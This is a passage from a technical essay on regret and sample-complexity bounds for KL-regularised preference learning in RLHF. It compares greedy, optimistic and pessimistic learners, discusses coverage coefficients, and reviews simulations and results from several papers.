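These figures are for policies that maximise the regularised objective exactly. In practice, training often stops before reaching that maximum, so the policy may stay closer to the reference than its nominal η implies.

### A bound without the eluder dimension

The exponential factor is less of a problem when the bounds for optimistic learners are also large. Those bounds grow with the eluder dimension d, which can be very large for a rich class of reward functions. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* shows that a greedy learner's bound need not depend on d.

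The proof for numeric feedback uses the limit on probability ratios differently. As before, the loss in round t is at most η times the mean squared error under some policy π_s between the learner's policy and the best one. Every earlier policy was also a Gibbs policy for rewards between 0 and 1, so π_s writes any response at most e^(2η) times as often as that earlier policy did. The data from all past rounds therefore help to limit the current error. With high probability, the squared errors of the current estimate under the t − 1 earlier policies add up to at most 72 log(2NT³/δ), where N is the number of candidate rewards. The mean squared error under π_s is then at most

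72 e^(2η) log(2NT³/δ) / (t − 1).

Summing over rounds gives a regret of at most

η + 72 η e^(2η) (1 + log T) log(2NT³/δ).

The bound for an optimistic learner is of order η d log(NT/δ). Ignoring constants, the greedy bound is smaller when d exceeds e^(2η) log T. After a million rounds, d must exceed about 100 at η = 1, 5,600 at η = 3 and 6.7 billion at η = 10.

For rewards that are linear in m features, d is of order m log T. The logarithms cancel, and the condition becomes e^(2η) < m. With 4,096 features, it holds for η up to about 4.2. Below that value, where regularisation is stronger, the greedy learner has the better guarantee, although this does not prove that its actual regret is lower.

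Both bounds still depend on the number of candidate rewards, N, through log N. If each response had its own unrelated reward, log N would grow with the number of possible responses, and neither bound would be useful for text.

The bound for greedy sampling improves even more under general preferences. Wu and colleagues had to account for an opponent that changes with the learner's policy, which gave a bound of order (ηe^(3η) + η³e^(9η)) d log(NT/δ). *When Greedy Sampling Explores* bounds the loss through the KL divergence between the learned policy and its best opponent, which reduces the factor in front of d to ηe^η. At η = 1, this factor falls from about 8,100 to 2.7, so the earlier bound was larger under general preferences mostly because of its proof. A second bound replaces d with log T and has a factor of ηe^(3η).

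### Why two sets of simulations disagree

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* also compares greedy sampling with an optimistic learner in a small numeric problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. Each run lasted 5,000 rounds, and results were averaged over ten random seeds for each of ten values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret at small and moderate values of η. As η increased, greedy sampling sometimes stayed concentrated on inferior responses, and the optimistic learner eventually did better.

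The low-η result differs from that of Wu and colleagues, who found greedy sampling slightly worse than optimism at η = 1. They used simulated comparisons instead of numeric rewards, and with Bradley-Terry preferences, both learners drew their second response from the reference policy. They also used a small, fixed multiplier of 0.3 or 0.5 on the bonus. A bonus large enough for a proof can cause much more exploration than a small problem requires, so the bonus size could explain part of the disagreement. Running both experiments with the same range of multipliers would test this.

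The new simulations support the claim that optimism becomes more useful as η grows, but they do not test the condition e^(2η) log T < d. With five candidates, 5,000 rounds, δ = 0.05 and η = 1, the regret bound for greedy sampling is about 156,000, but regret cannot exceed 5,000 because the loss in each round is at most η.

### Regret against a regularised target

Both kinds of bound measure loss against the best policy under the KL penalty, whose expected reward can be well below the highest possible. Suppose a learner knows every reward in the three-response example exactly. At η = 1, its regularised regret is zero, but its expected reward is only 0.518, compared with 1.0 for always writing C. Over a million rounds, the difference adds up to about 482,000 in reward. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, also caution that an algorithm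 with logarithmic regularised regret may not have optimal ordinary regret.

A standard argument gives a value of η large enough to get close to the highest reward. If the highest-reward response has reference probability p, a policy that always writes it has a KL divergence of log(1/p). The value of this policy is therefore the highest reward minus log(1/p)/η. The best regularised policy has at least this value, so its expected reward falls short of the maximum by at most log(1/p)/η. For C, p is 0.01 and log(1/p) is 4.6, so an η of at least 46 guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.1. In this example, an η of about 12 is enough. The factor e^(2η) is about 40 billion at η = 12.2 and 10^40 at η = 46.

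The faster rate also disappears when the aim is ordinary reward. To come within ε of the highest reward, the argument calls for an η of about log(1/p)/ε. An optimistic learner needs on the order of η d log N / ε samples, and substituting this η gives

d × log N × log(1/p) / ε².

This is the same 1/ε² rate as in ordinary bandits. In the greedy bound, the exponential factor becomes (1/p)^(2/ε), which is much worse.

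Whether this matters depends on why developers include the KL penalty. If they want the model to stay close to the reference, for example because they don't fully trust the reward model, regularised regret measures what they care about. If they use the penalty mainly to keep training stable, they care more about response quality. The language-model experiments described earlier measured win rates, reward scores or test results, without a penalty for KL divergence.

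### The best possible online rates

Optimism avoids the exponential factor when feedback is numeric and each response has a separate reward. Ji and colleagues analyse a learner that adds a bonus of √(2 log(TK/δ)/n) to the average reward of a response drawn n times, where K is the number of responses. The learner caps this sum at 1 and uses the resulting Gibbs policy. Its regret depends on how η compares with √(T/K).

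| Regularisation | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| η below √(T/K) | ηK log² T | ηK log(T/(η²K)) |
| η above √(T/K) | √(KT log T) | √(KT) |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms of K. With 100 responses and a million rounds, the boundary is at η = 100. Above that value, the penalty is too weak to affect the rate, and the problem behaves like an ordinary bandit problem.

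To see where the lower bound for strong regularisation comes from, suppose the reference policy is uniform and the rewards are nearly equal. After t rounds, each response has been drawn about t/K times, too few to detect a reward difference of √(K/t). Any near-optimal policy still gives each response a probability of about 1/K, so misjudging one response adds about η × (K/t) × (1/K) = η/t to that round's regret. If the learner misjudges a constant fraction of the K responses, the round's regret is on the order of ηK/t. Summed over T rounds, this gives a regret that grows like ηK log T, which no exploration rule can avoid.

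Ji and colleagues found the same change in behaviour in simulations with four responses and a million rounds. Without a penalty, the highest regret across the problems they tried grew like √T. With a penalty (finite η), the growth slowed as the run continued, and it slowed more at smaller η.

These results show that the regret of a good optimistic learner grows only linearly with η before reaching the √T rate. The greedy learner in the earlier two-response example had regret of order e^η/η, so the two approaches differ substantially when η is large.

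### Which policy the data must cover

With fixed data, the guarantees for greedy and pessimistic learners depend on different kinds of coverage. The coefficient in Wu and colleagues' theorems, C_ref, measures how well the data represent the reference policy. They call this single-policy coverage, though that term usually means that the data represent the best policy.

Even when the reference policy generated the data, the greedy bound depends on the greatest possible distance between the best policy and the reference, while a pessimistic bound can use the actual distance. Let C* be the largest ratio of the best policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. In the three-response example, C* is 1.6 at η = 1 and 56 at η = 10. In general, C* can be as large as e^η, which is 2.7 at η = 1 and 22,000 at η = 10. The theorem for greedy sampling uses an even larger value, e^(2η+1).

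*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* shows that pessimism is close to optimal in this setting. With S prompts, A responses per prompt and n numeric rewards, the pessimistic learner's loss is at most of order

ηSAC*/n when η is below √(n/(SAC*)), and √(SAC*/n) when it is above,

up to logarithmic factors. The lower bounds match, so no algorithm can do much better over all problems with the same C*. For one prompt with three responses, η = 10 and C* = 56, the faster 1/n rate begins after about 17,000 samples.

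The slower rate depends on the number of responses, A, because the KL penalty makes the best policy spread its probability over tied responses. Suppose that 30 of 90 equally common responses share the highest reward. Without a penalty, a best policy can put all its probability on one of them, which makes its largest probability ratio 90. With a weak penalty, the best policy spreads its probability over all 30, so the ratio is only 3. C* can therefore be low even when the learner still has many rewards to estimate.

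Reference coverage is more restrictive when the data come from a policy other than the reference policy. Suppose the three-response data contain 98 samples of C, one of A and one of B, and η = 50. The best policy almost always produces C, so the data cover it very well. But the reference policy produces A 90% of the time, and A makes up only 1% of the data, so C_ref is at least 90² = 8,100.

This mismatch can make a greedy learner lose a lot of reward. Suppose C always gives a reward of 1, while A gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. With probability one half, the single sample of A gives a 1, and the learner estimates A's reward to be as high as C's. The Gibbs policy then generates A at least 90% of the time and loses about 0.4. A pessimistic learner subtracts a large penalty from A's estimated reward and a small one from C's, so it chooses C. This kind of mismatch can arise with public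 data sets such as UltraFeedback.

The definition of C_ref also causes a problem for text. Wu and colleagues define it using the observed frequencies of responses in the data, so C_ref is infinite if the reference policy could write a response that never appears there. This happens with every real text dataset, since it can contain only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Defining C_ref using the probabilities of the policy that wrote the data would avoid this.

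Pessimism is not always necessary, even without a KL penalty. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* considers n samples in which all A arms are equally common and K of them are inferior. Choosing the arm with the highest average has a loss of order K/√(An), and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. With 100 arms, half of them inferior, and 10,000 samples, K/√(An) is 0.05. A pessimism penalty would not help much here because the arms have similar sample sizes.

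In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) find more broadly that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules can all be minimax optimal, meaning they achieve the best possible worst-case rate. Pessimism has an advantage under a different criterion, which gives more weight to problems where the value of the best arm is easy to estimate. This is consistent with Rashidinejad and colleagues' example of a greedy failure, because its data cover the best arm well. If the best arm has few samples, pessimism can reject it, and the worst case is bad for every rule.

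### When varied responses make greed safe

Assumptions about the features of responses can remove the exponential factor from a greedy guarantee. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, give each response d features and set the probability that the first response wins to

μ(φ₁ᵀ Θ φ₂),

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the two feature vectors and μ is a known curve such as the logistic function. The unknown matrix Θ changes sign when transposed, so swapping the responses reverses the prediction. The model can represent cycles.

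Their proof bounds the loss by the squared error under the learner's own policy, without switching to the reference policy and back. Let X be the learner's loss against its best opponent, D the distance between their two policies, and e the typical estimation error. Leaving out constants and a smaller term in e², the argument combines two inequalities:

X ≤ D e and X ≥ D²/η.

The first holds because the errors cancel when the two policies are the same. The second follows from the curvature of the penalty. Together they give D ≤ ηe, and therefore X ≤ ηe². This step does not use the Gibbs formula, so it works for any strongly convex penalty, not just KL.

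The resulting regret for greedy sampling is at most of order

ηd⁴(log T)²/C_min or d²√(T/C_min),

whichever is smaller, up to further logarithmic factors. It grows linearly with η, but C_min must be positive. This quantity measures feature coverage and depends on the available responses. Lee and colleagues therefore remove the exponential by assuming enough variety in the features, and a small C_min can still make the bound very large. The dependence on d is also steep. With 4,096 features, d⁴ is about 2.8 × 10^14, which e^(2η) does not reach until η is about 17.

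A second algorithm, designed for high-dimensional problems, explores for a fixed period and then commits to a policy. Its regret is of order √(ηrT)/C_min², where Θ has rank at most 2r. This grows faster with T than the first algorithm's regret, but it depends on the rank instead of the number of features, although the features may also affect C_min.

Greedy learning can also work without any KL penalty. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2021) shows that it achieves the optimal rate in a linear bandit with two arms if the contexts vary enough. The variation provides information about every feature even when the learner always picks the arm that currently looks best. Varied prompts could help a language model in the same way, provided the features that make a rare response good also appear in the responses it already writes. If such a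 feature appears only in the rare response, more prompts of the same kind will not reveal its value.
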